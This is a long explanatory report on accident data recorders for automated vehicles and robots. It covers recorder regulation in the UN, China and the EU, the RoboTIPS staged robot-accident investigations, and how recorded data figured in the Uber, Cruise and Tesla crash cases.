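GlobalAutoRegs' list of papers from autumn 2026 includes two other open questions. Britain asked what a vehicle must record after stopping itself safely. Japan asked what to do about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Japan was concerned that investigators would struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. The DSSAD's images and the car's path can show that the car drove at a visible cyclist but not why it did so, and the same limit applies to any robot that a neural network controls.

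### China

China began requiring recorders in vehicles with automated driving before the UN vote. Its mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires recorders to store data on the vehicle's motion, the state of the automated system, the surroundings and the driver. A second standard, GB 44721-2026, sets safety requirements for the driving system itself and takes effect in July 2027.

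China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, so UN Regulation 185 will not apply there. A company that sells the same robotaxi in Shanghai and Munich will have to satisfy both the Chinese and UN recorder rules, and China's vote for the global technical regulation doesn't guarantee that the two will converge.

### Three EU laws

A 2019 EU vehicle safety regulation requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated models. Three broader laws are not limited to cars.

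The new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which for a robot's log could mean explaining what "decision number 20" was. If the maker fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. This gives claimants a remedy when a company withholds data, as companies have done after real accidents.

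The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the maker has. A company that never recorded anything has nothing to withhold, so the directive by itself could give makers a reason not to fit a recorder. Its preamble partly addresses this: if another law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, that failure also counts towards a presumption of defect. A car maker that leaves out a DSSAD could therefore lose its defence in court as well as its approval. Where no law requires logging, the claimant can rely on another rule, which lets a court presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

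The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, makers must enable recording of data on the safety-related decision process, and the data must be kept for one year. For safety software in general, the machine must also keep a five-year log of the versions installed after it went on sale. This log would show which version was running on the day in question, a point that often comes up in disputes about updates.

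The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after sale. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these rules to a list of sensitive uses from August 2026 and to AI safety components in certain products from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to ERTICO's news list. In its proposal for that law, the Commission delayed the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The logging duty does not cover cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

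### Home, care and humanoid robots

No law in the table requires a home, care or humanoid robot to carry anything like a DSSAD. The closest requirement is the Machinery Regulation's log of safety-related decisions, which may not cover all of these robots. The regulation exempts many household appliances intended for domestic use, so the duty could apply to a robot in a care home but not to a similar one in a private flat. A maker could also argue that a neural network whose weights no longer change after sale isn't "self-evolving", however little anyone understands its decisions.

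Suppose Rose, the woman whose robot failed to call for help, lived in the EU and bought her robot in 2027. Her best tool would probably be her right to data under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act lets users of a connected product obtain the data that its use generates and pass them to anyone they choose. For cars, Taylor Wessing's *FAQ access to vehicle data and data governance* (2026) explains that the company holding the data, usually the manufacturer, must supply them without undue delay and free of charge. Rose could ask for the record of lost connections and give it to an engineer, but the Act would not help her if the robot had kept no such record.

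Buyers can use IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, to ask for more transparency than the law requires. It grades transparency from level 0 (none) to level 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot can therefore be easy for its user to question but useless to an investigator, or the reverse.

For users, the levels build up as follows:

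1. The maker supplies documentation that explains how the robot behaves in typical situations.
2. The maker supplies interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the robot just did something and get a short answer.
4. The user can ask what it would do in some hypothetical situation.
5. The robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the person.

Level 3 would at least have let Rose ask her robot why it kept announcing a lost connection.

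The levels for investigators in IEEE 7001 concern recorders, and the higher ones call for recording decisions and reasons as well as sensor data. The draft for social robots is less demanding because it leaves decisions and reasons optional. But IEEE 7001 does not set a minimum level, so a maker can choose level 0 unless a buyer or regulator requires a higher one. A care home, for example, could write "level 4 for investigators" into its purchase contract.

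### Who may read the data, and what the privacy objection gets right

The UN rules leave much of this to national law. According to guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone entitled to the data must be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. Without that rule, investigators might need the manufacturer's equipment and cooperation to read the record. In vehicles with manual controls, the display must also show when the automated system was switched on and off.

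The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, raised two privacy objections to the draft. The draft referred to "authorized entities" without defining them or stating what legal process they would need, and it seemed to allow some data, including location, to appear on the vehicle's infotainment screen, where other people might see it. Recorders also raise constitutional questions in the United States, where police generally need a warrant for a search.

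The guidance limits what must be shown on the screen to activation and deactivation, and allows restrictions on the time stamps to comply with data protection law. There is still no common rule on who counts as authorised. The United States has a rule for ordinary crash recorders. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent, a court order or one of a few listed purposes, such as a federal safety investigation.

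UN Regulation 160, on crash recorders in cars, protects privacy by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time, according to the version on EUR-Lex. Someone who stole the file would learn little about anyone, but an investigator would need other evidence, such as having removed the recorder from the wreck, to link the file to the accident.

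A DSSAD can't work that way because its main purpose is to show who was driving at a particular moment, which requires time stamps. The compulsory images also capture people outside the car, such as pedestrians, and the owner can't consent for them. The short recording window limits this problem, since the rule requires 14 seconds of images around an event rather than continuous filming. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but it would get worse if regulators also required recordings of near misses and defined them loosely, because every hard stop might then save images of whoever was nearby.

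### The cost objection

CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* welcomed the UN rules on behalf of Europe's car suppliers but warned about "excessive or non-essential data retention". The association expects such retention to raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and create compliance bottlenecks, but gives no figures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that regulators acknowledge in the draft global regulation's preamble that they have no quantitative data on costs either.

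A rough calculation suggests that the industry's objection about data is weak for collisions but stronger for triggers that fire too readily. The camera on the simulated hospital robot described earlier produced about 26.6 MB a second, so a fourteen-second clip would take up about 373 MB. That is easy to store after a crash, even with several cameras and no compression. But if a lorry braked hard ten times a day and the recorder saved a clip each time, after six months it would hold 1,800 clips and about 670 GB from one camera. The industry's complaint about using sudden deceleration as a trigger therefore deserves more attention than its general complaint about data.

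Regulators have mostly answered objections by pointing to what investigators need. In March 2026 the working group decided that ordinary crash recorders should take certain readings ten times a second rather than twice. Industry had objected to the burden of the higher rate, but the group chose it because regulators wanted the extra detail for reconstructing accidents. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 7 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. With only two readings a second, investigators might not be able to tell whether a car braked before or after it reached a crossing.

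Chen and Hynd responded by cutting the list. They asked collision investigators which items were "must haves" and which only "nice to haves", wrote specifications for the priority items, and checked against existing standards that vehicles could supply them. They also used hypothetical accidents to show why each item was necessary. Industry and regulators could use the same method to argue about specific fields, which would be more useful than arguing about whether there are too many overall.

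### Learning or blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets international rules that keep air accident investigations separate from blame and restrict how the evidence is used. A country may release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation only if the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

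This protection is limited. In the United States, a claimant in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident as evidence. But the claimant can use the investigators' factual findings and have their own experts study the flight data and draw their own conclusions.

EU law limits how data from ordinary crash recorders can be used. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, which includes the approval of vehicle systems, and the recorder may not store anything that would identify the car or its owner. Under the Machinery Regulation, the log of safety-related decisions similarly exists "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies with the rules. It is unclear how this fits with the Product Liability Directive, under which a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.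 If an injured worker relies on the directive to request the log, the maker will presumably argue that "exclusively" rules out disclosure. In principle, the better reading is that the word limits only what inspectors may do with the log and doesn't prevent an injured person from obtaining it, but a court would have to decide.

The DSSAD does not separate evidence of responsibility from evidence of safety problems. Chen and Hynd list both among its objectives. In their example, a record confirming that the automated system was in control would make the manufacturer or, in Britain, the company authorised to answer for the vehicle legally liable instead of the person on board. That is a little too simple, because the system can be in control without being at fault, as when a drunk driver hits a car that is driving itself well. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, also expects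 the recorded data to be particularly relevant to insurers and enforcement authorities.

Britain separates safety investigators from the people who establish blame, instead of separating the data. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability. Police and insurers can pursue those questions themselves. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim of an accident caused by an automated vehicle while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money afterwards from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to wait for two companies to resolve a dispute over a log. Much of the 2024 Act still depended on detailed regulations when Gardner wrote in July 2026, so it was not yet clear how freely the inspectors would share their findings.

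The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers in the United States, fears that recorder data, incident reports and safety documents will together give claimants a large body of evidence, because American courts let each side demand so much from the other. It asks for legal protection so that a company's internal safety analyses cannot count as admissions in a lawsuit. A good argument for this is that an engineer who knows a frank memo will be read out in court may write a vaguer one. But the aviation board that has similar protection is a public body that publishes its findings, whereas a protected car maker could keep its analysis secret. A fairer rule would protect the analysis only if the company gives it to a safety regulator, and would give the injured person access to the raw recorder data in every case.

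## Staged accidents investigated with recorder data

Few home or workplace robots carry a recorder, so researchers have had to stage accidents to test whether a robot's log helps an inquiry. The main project to do this is RoboTIPS, which the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the University of Oxford began in 2019 as a five-year project.

### How the project stages an accident

Winfield and colleagues describe the method in their 2024 paper on the exoskeleton trial. One volunteer plays the victim. Others play direct witnesses, who see the accident or find the victim, and indirect witnesses, such as a manager or the manufacturer's representative. Only the volunteer playing the victim knows the whole story beforehand, so that he or she won't be frightened. The others know their own roles and wait in a side room until the stage manager calls them. None of the volunteers have to learn lines. If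 the script includes an injury, the stage manager stops the action and helps the victim into position.

Two investigators arrive later the same day, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They interview the witnesses and read the log to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Winfield and colleagues maintain that the investigation is real even though the accident is simulated. That is mostly fair, though they accept that an inquiry into a real accident would take weeks or months and use a larger team.

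### The exoskeleton trial

According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*, the exoskeleton trial took place on 21 February 2024. In the staged scenario, Paul works in a warehouse, wearing a powered exoskeleton to lift containers onto high shelves, while Mike scans the labels and supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, but Paul denies it.

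Mike goes home. Paul ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps working without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. A paramedic can't move his injured arm because the exoskeleton is too stiff. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

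The real exoskeleton, from the company Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg and powers only elbow bending and straightening. It reads the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles (electromyography, or EMG) to decide when to drive each elbow. Its recorder took 12 values once a second: four EMG readings, from the biceps and triceps of each arm; a decision signal for each elbow; and each elbow's position, torque and temperature. A microcontroller in the exoskeleton sent these over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them, but on the day a fault kept the EMG readings out of the log.

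The investigators, Carl Macrae and Jack Hughes, soon realised they had two accidents to explain. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the EMG readings, the investigators had low confidence in this, although Winfield and colleagues wrote "reasonable confidence" in a draft of the paper. Low confidence seems right, because the position readings cover only the elbows, and a man can shove someone with his whole weight without bending his elbows much. The readings are also a second apart, so a shove can begin and end between them. The organisers couldn't check this answer against the script, because the scenario leaves open whether Paul pushed Mike.

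The investigators had high confidence in their account of the fall. Paul had ignored his manager and broken the company's safety rules by working unsupervised, and the exoskeleton had lost all power. At the time of the fall, every value in the log dropped to zero. They made four recommendations:

1. Co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer.
2. A senior manager's instruction to stop work, or to wait for a supervisor, should be mandatory.
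3. The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that a power failure cannot freeze it under load.
4. An alarm should tell the wearer if the EMG sensors have failed.

The fourth came out of the unplanned fault but may not address it. If the sensors themselves had failed, the exoskeleton should have stopped following the wearer's muscles, but Winfield and colleagues report that it otherwise worked normally. An alarm for data missing from the recorder would better fit the fault they describe.

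### Power cut or lost link?

Winfield and colleagues call the all-zero records "clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss". But later in the same paper they report from the debriefing that such records could mean either the robot or the recorder had failed, so it is more accurate to call the evidence ambiguous.

The temperature values show what kind of zeros these were. A motor at room temperature does not cool to zero degrees in a second, whatever happens to its power supply, so that zero cannot be a genuine measurement. It most likely means that no reading arrived. A power cut would have that effect. But if the laptop's software writes zeros whenever it receives nothing, so would a dropped Bluetooth link or a crashed microcontroller. In that case

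P(zeros | power cut) ÷ P(zeros | lost link) ≈ 1

and the zeros leave an investigator as unsure between the two explanations as before.

Witness evidence has to settle whether the link or the power failed. The paramedic's evidence of a stiff arm points to a loss of power, because the link only carries data out to the laptop and losing it would not stiffen an arm. Paul's account also suggests a loss of power, but the volunteer who played him knew the script.

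The order of events is also uncertain, because the recorder took only one reading per second and a box falls half a metre in about a third of a second. If Paul had dropped the box first and pulled out a power lead as he fell, the log could look the same.

The investigators concluded that the power failed while Paul was lifting a box. This matches the story but not the exoskeleton's actual state because, for safety, the team had disconnected the power while the volunteer was not moving a box. The last torque readings before the zeros should have shown that the arms were not holding one. Winfield and colleagues do not say whether anyone checked.

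One remedy proposed in the debriefing was a "heartbeat" record, which would show that the robot is powered up and working. This would distinguish a working robot whose readings are zero from one that has stopped sending. But if the heartbeat is sent over the same Bluetooth link, losing the link will stop it just as a power cut does. A recorder on the robot with its own small battery would be better, because it could keep recording through either failure. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 has optional fields for battery level and WiFi status, which would at least show a battery running down or a signal fading. The exoskeleton's 12 values included nothing equivalent.

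### Reading the log

Macrae and Hughes found the log hard to interpret. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team, and they wanted a tool that could plot values over time or play the events back. Engineers want similar tools for investigating failures in their own robots. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists a slider for moving through time, a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture and plots of its control variables.

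Better displays may make robot recordings easier to study without making people more confident in their conclusions. In *Behavior Graphs* (2026), 18 participants studied recorded runs of a robot on three tasks and chose what extra training data to collect. When they had a graph of the robot's behaviour, they reported less effort and less time pressure, but no more confidence in their choice. They were trying to improve the robot rather than attribute fault.

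The two investigators also wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked more pointed questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive and still mislead because it records only part of what happened. A larger team could have one member read the log first while another interviews the witnesses without having seen it.

### The care robot and the toy dog

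The project first staged the case of Rose, whose robot failed to call for help after she fell. All the actors in the April 2022 pilot were men, so Rose became Ross. A humanoid robot called Pepper wandered around the kitchen. Winfield (2022) says in his blog post *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* that the witnesses were not always reliable. He withheld the findings because he planned to repeat the accident with new volunteers, which the team did that July.

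RoboTIPS (2025) reports on its news page that both pairs of investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. In 2022 the project promised a full report, but its own list, *publications and useful links*, contains no paper devoted to this trial, so readers cannot learn how the investigators used the log to reach their conclusions.

The June 2023 trial concerned a girl who becomes addictively attached to a robot dog, and a software virus that changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the project staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used the log and witness accounts to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. Such a log can show when the dog began to act differently, but evidence of the effect on the girl has to come from people who know her. In their 2020 chapter, Winfield and colleagues had expected one of the three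 trials to involve an autonomous vehicle, which would have given investigators a much faster accident to reconstruct. The third trial involved an exoskeleton instead.

The investigators were less independent than the project first intended. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, ruled out project researchers as investigators. Yet Macrae, who co-wrote that paper, led the investigation in all three simulations, according to Winfield (2024) in *New paper*. Macrae was an obvious choice because he is an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, but he had also co-written the chapter in which a fictional team solves Rose's case. The staged version may have had a different cause, and nothing suggests that anyone told him what it was.

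Keri Grieman, one of the pilot's two investigators, had a similar connection. Weeks earlier, in The Next Web's *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (2022), she had described the ethical black box as something "we have created". An investigator without such a connection might have noticed sooner that the recorder was no help.

### What witnesses forget

An online study gives a better idea of what a log might add to testimony. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, interviewed 22 people over Zoom in November 2020. Each played Rose's neighbour, saw drawings of her flat and decided what to do after finding her on the floor. During the role-play, the interviewer said that the robot had moved closer, or that it had asked for help because it could not connect to the internet. Straight afterwards, a fictional manager asked what the participant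 had seen.

Several participants did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the interviewer prompted them. A recorder could fill such gaps. Webb and colleagues accept that participants, who were at home with phones and family nearby, may not have been concentrating, so the study may exaggerate how much real witnesses forget. But a real investigator would arrive days later rather than minutes later, when witnesses may have forgotten more.

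Seven participants tried to find out why the robot was offline or to reconnect it, for instance by looking for a reset button. A well-meaning neighbour could do the same after a real accident, so a recorder needs to keep its records through a restart.

### Explanations drawn from a log

Rose's family would probably never read a raw log and would want a person or a program to explain it. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) presents a chat program that uses a language model to turn log messages from ROS, the common robot software, into plain-language answers. Such answers can be wrong, as Fernández-Becerra and colleagues found with Llama 2, so it matters whether people can recognize the wrong ones.

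The available experiments mostly measure whether people like explanations. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and staff watched a mobile robot with and without explanations of its behaviour. Explanations raised their self-rated trust by 16.7% and self-rated understanding by 23.3%. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compared an experimental version of a robot's explanations with two alternatives. The robot explained decisions that involved rules, such as why it had not left a shop with everything it was holding. The participants, of whom the statistics imply there were 89, found the experimental version more intelligible than either alternative (p < .001). Trust also differed across the three versions (p = .005), but the experimental version's lead over one of the alternatives was not statistically significant (p = .060).

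Neither experiment used the log of an accident. Higher trust is also a poor measure of success in an inquiry, where people should believe correct explanations and doubt wrong ones. If fluent explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct, they add to the danger that Macrae and Hughes saw in logs. A more useful experiment would plant errors in some of the explanations and count how many people noticed them.

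### Would the investigators have managed without the log?

None of the RoboTIPS trials had a second team investigate without the log. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a "critical role", but that is a judgement about how one team reached its findings. In the exoskeleton trial, Paul's and the paramedic's evidence suggested that the machine had stopped working, so a second team might have suspected a power failure without the log.

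The closest comparison is *Skeptic* (2026), in which an AI agent diagnoses why a robot failed a task and then tries a repair. The average success rate was 70.1% without a log of events and 80.8% with one. In one case, the robot's hand had stopped short of a bowl and closed without touching it, and the agent without the log concluded that the bowl was impossible to grasp. With the log, the agent tried approaching from another direction, and success in held-out tests rose from 0% to 45%. This is decent evidence that a log can prevent a wrong diagnosis. But the agent could test its diagnosis by running the task again, which accident investigators usually can't do.

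The planted causes also limit the RoboTIPS results. The people who wrote the exoskeleton accident scenario also helped build the recorder, and they chose a total power cut, which is one of the easiest faults to spot in a log. A slightly late decision signal or a sensor that read 10% too low would have been a harder test.

The trials are also very few. Counting the pilot, the investigators found the planted cause in all four, but teams that were right only 47% of the time would do the same in about one of every twenty sets of four trials (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

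Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat their trials exactly, but say this is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. Other researchers deal with the problem by using many participants, and the project's first plan, proposed by Winkle and colleagues, would have made that fairly easy. It was to photograph the scene, take written statements from the witnesses, and give both to the investigators along with the log. The same file could go to any number of teams, with the log left out for half of them. If the log raised the share of correct findings from 50% to 80%, roughly 40 teams in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

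## Real accidents and what the records settled

Three American road accidents, in 2018, 2019 and 2023, involved people and companies who stood to lose money, jobs or their freedom because of what the logs contained. Volunteers in staged accidents don't face those risks. All three vehicles recorded the accident in detail, and the recordings survived. People argued over who could get the recordings and how to divide the blame after reading them.

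### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated. Uber gave it data on the whole trip and a replay of the sensor readings, and from these the investigators worked out how the software had labelled the woman as the car approached:

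| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
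| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions. But whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded those positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. By the time it ended, the software could not prevent the crash with the braking Uber allowed, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before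 impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the pause cost. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Steady braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

or about 17 mph. However, Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The pause sounds like the worst part of the design, but removing it alone would have helped only a little.

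Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation suggests that the car's original braking system was a better safeguard than the one in use that night.

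The NTSB depended on Uber for most of this evidence. Fortune (2018) reported soon after the crash that no standard yet existed for the data such cars should provide. Volvo's factory-fitted modules allowed a partial check. They had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data on the car's movements, which agreed with Uber's, but nothing on how Uber's software had labelled the woman. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Recorded sensor data make it possible to test such a claim, if someone other than the company can run the test.

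### Did the operator absorb Uber's blame?

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until after the crash. But other records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show. She had last touched the display 19 minutes before the crash, and it had shown nothing since then that needed a response. The cabin video showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, and about five of the last six seconds before the crash, looking down towards where she had put her phone.

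The Tempe operator was only partly what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because she could probably have prevented the crash. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road surface allowed would have stopped in about 52 metres, the distance the car covered in the last 2.7 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

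In the car's forward-facing video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, too late for the operator to stop. Investigators returned to the road at the same time of night and could see considerably further than the video suggested, so the video alone was not a sound reason to excuse the operator.

Still, Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency, then made her job harder by cutting the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash. It could review cabin videos to check whether its operators were paying attention, but it rarely did. People who monitor a reliable machine for long periods tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of this "automation complacency".

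The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. That seems a defensible account, though ranking Uber's failures second makes the company look better than it should. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Watching the road was within her control, but she took all of the criminal punishment for a failure that she shared with her employer.

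Without the software's log, the case against the safety driver would have looked even stronger. Investigators would still have had the video of her looking down and the record of the programme she was streaming, but much less evidence that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and failed to act.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

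Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again a twentieth of a second later, too soon for the remote operators in Arizona to intervene. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, partly because the car's body hid her from its laser sensors. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The taxi stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact because it detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

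Cruise had all of this on video, but controlled who saw it. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, police let Cruise take the car to its own premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second clip. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system sent no notice of it until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

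More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials later that day. Those who briefed the regulators did not mention it. They intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems probably disrupted the playback in three of the meetings.

NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day. But Cruise's written report, also sent that day, left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that Cruise showed it only part of the accident and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Many of the Cruise employees at the meetings insist that they played the full video. The car's movements are on record to a hundredth of a second, but Quinn Emanuel's review could not establish which video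 the department saw at the meeting the day after the accident.

Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for the federal crime of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

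The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, and it deserves more weight because the company hired the firm. It does not prove what any particular employee intended, however, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

Cruise's records also did not establish what the remote operators knew. One operator told a Cruise interviewer about seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel considered such accounts unverified and contrary to most of the evidence. The firm learned of two of these operators only after Cruise had made large job cuts. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. Where people supervise a robot remotely, its maker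 should therefore also record what appears on their screens and how they respond.

The camera images that the new UN rules require would have partly helped. If the impact had triggered the recording, the seven seconds of images after it would have shown the taxi setting off again and most of the dragging, but not the last 1.8 seconds before the taxi stopped. More importantly, a rule on what a vehicle must store would not have made Cruise describe the dragging in its report.

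### Key Largo, 2019

In the third case, Tesla told a court that it did not have the recording, which had been on its servers since the day of the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Autopilot alone would have kept to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

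After a crash, a Tesla normally compresses its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video showing what the car detected, how its software interpreted that data and what commands the software gave. McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek's (2025) account of the trial evidence.

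Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla has said that it searched its servers using the two identifiers under which it files snapshots, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. It maintained this position in court.

But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data from one of the car's chips. The plaintiffs' experts also found that the car had sent the whole snapshot to Tesla after the crash.

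The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, either to decide the case in their favour or to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to find the file, but was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information". She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Electrek's report accuses Tesla of deliberate deception, which goes further than the judge's finding, although she ruled three months before the trial.

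The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter, and its presumption of defect seems the better rule for a case like this one. An injured person can rarely prove why a company failed to find a file on its own servers, and the company has less reason to search carefully if the worst likely outcome is paying for the other side's experts.

The plaintiffs were also lucky, because if the highway patrol had returned the car and an insurer had scrapped it, they would have had no copy to challenge Tesla's denial. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to tell their insurers to hold a wrecked car until someone establishes what happened. Requiring the maker to deposit a copy, or at least a hash of it, with an outside party would be more dependable. A deposited hash would have shown in 2023 that the file existed, though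 not where Tesla had put it.

### What the jury made of the Tesla data

By June 2025, the two sides agreed on much of what the car had done. The same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not sound a warning or use its emergency brakes. The plaintiffs said the radar detected the Chevrolet from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds' travel at 62 mph. McGee told police that he hit the brakes as soon as he sat up, but according to the order he did not brake before the collision.

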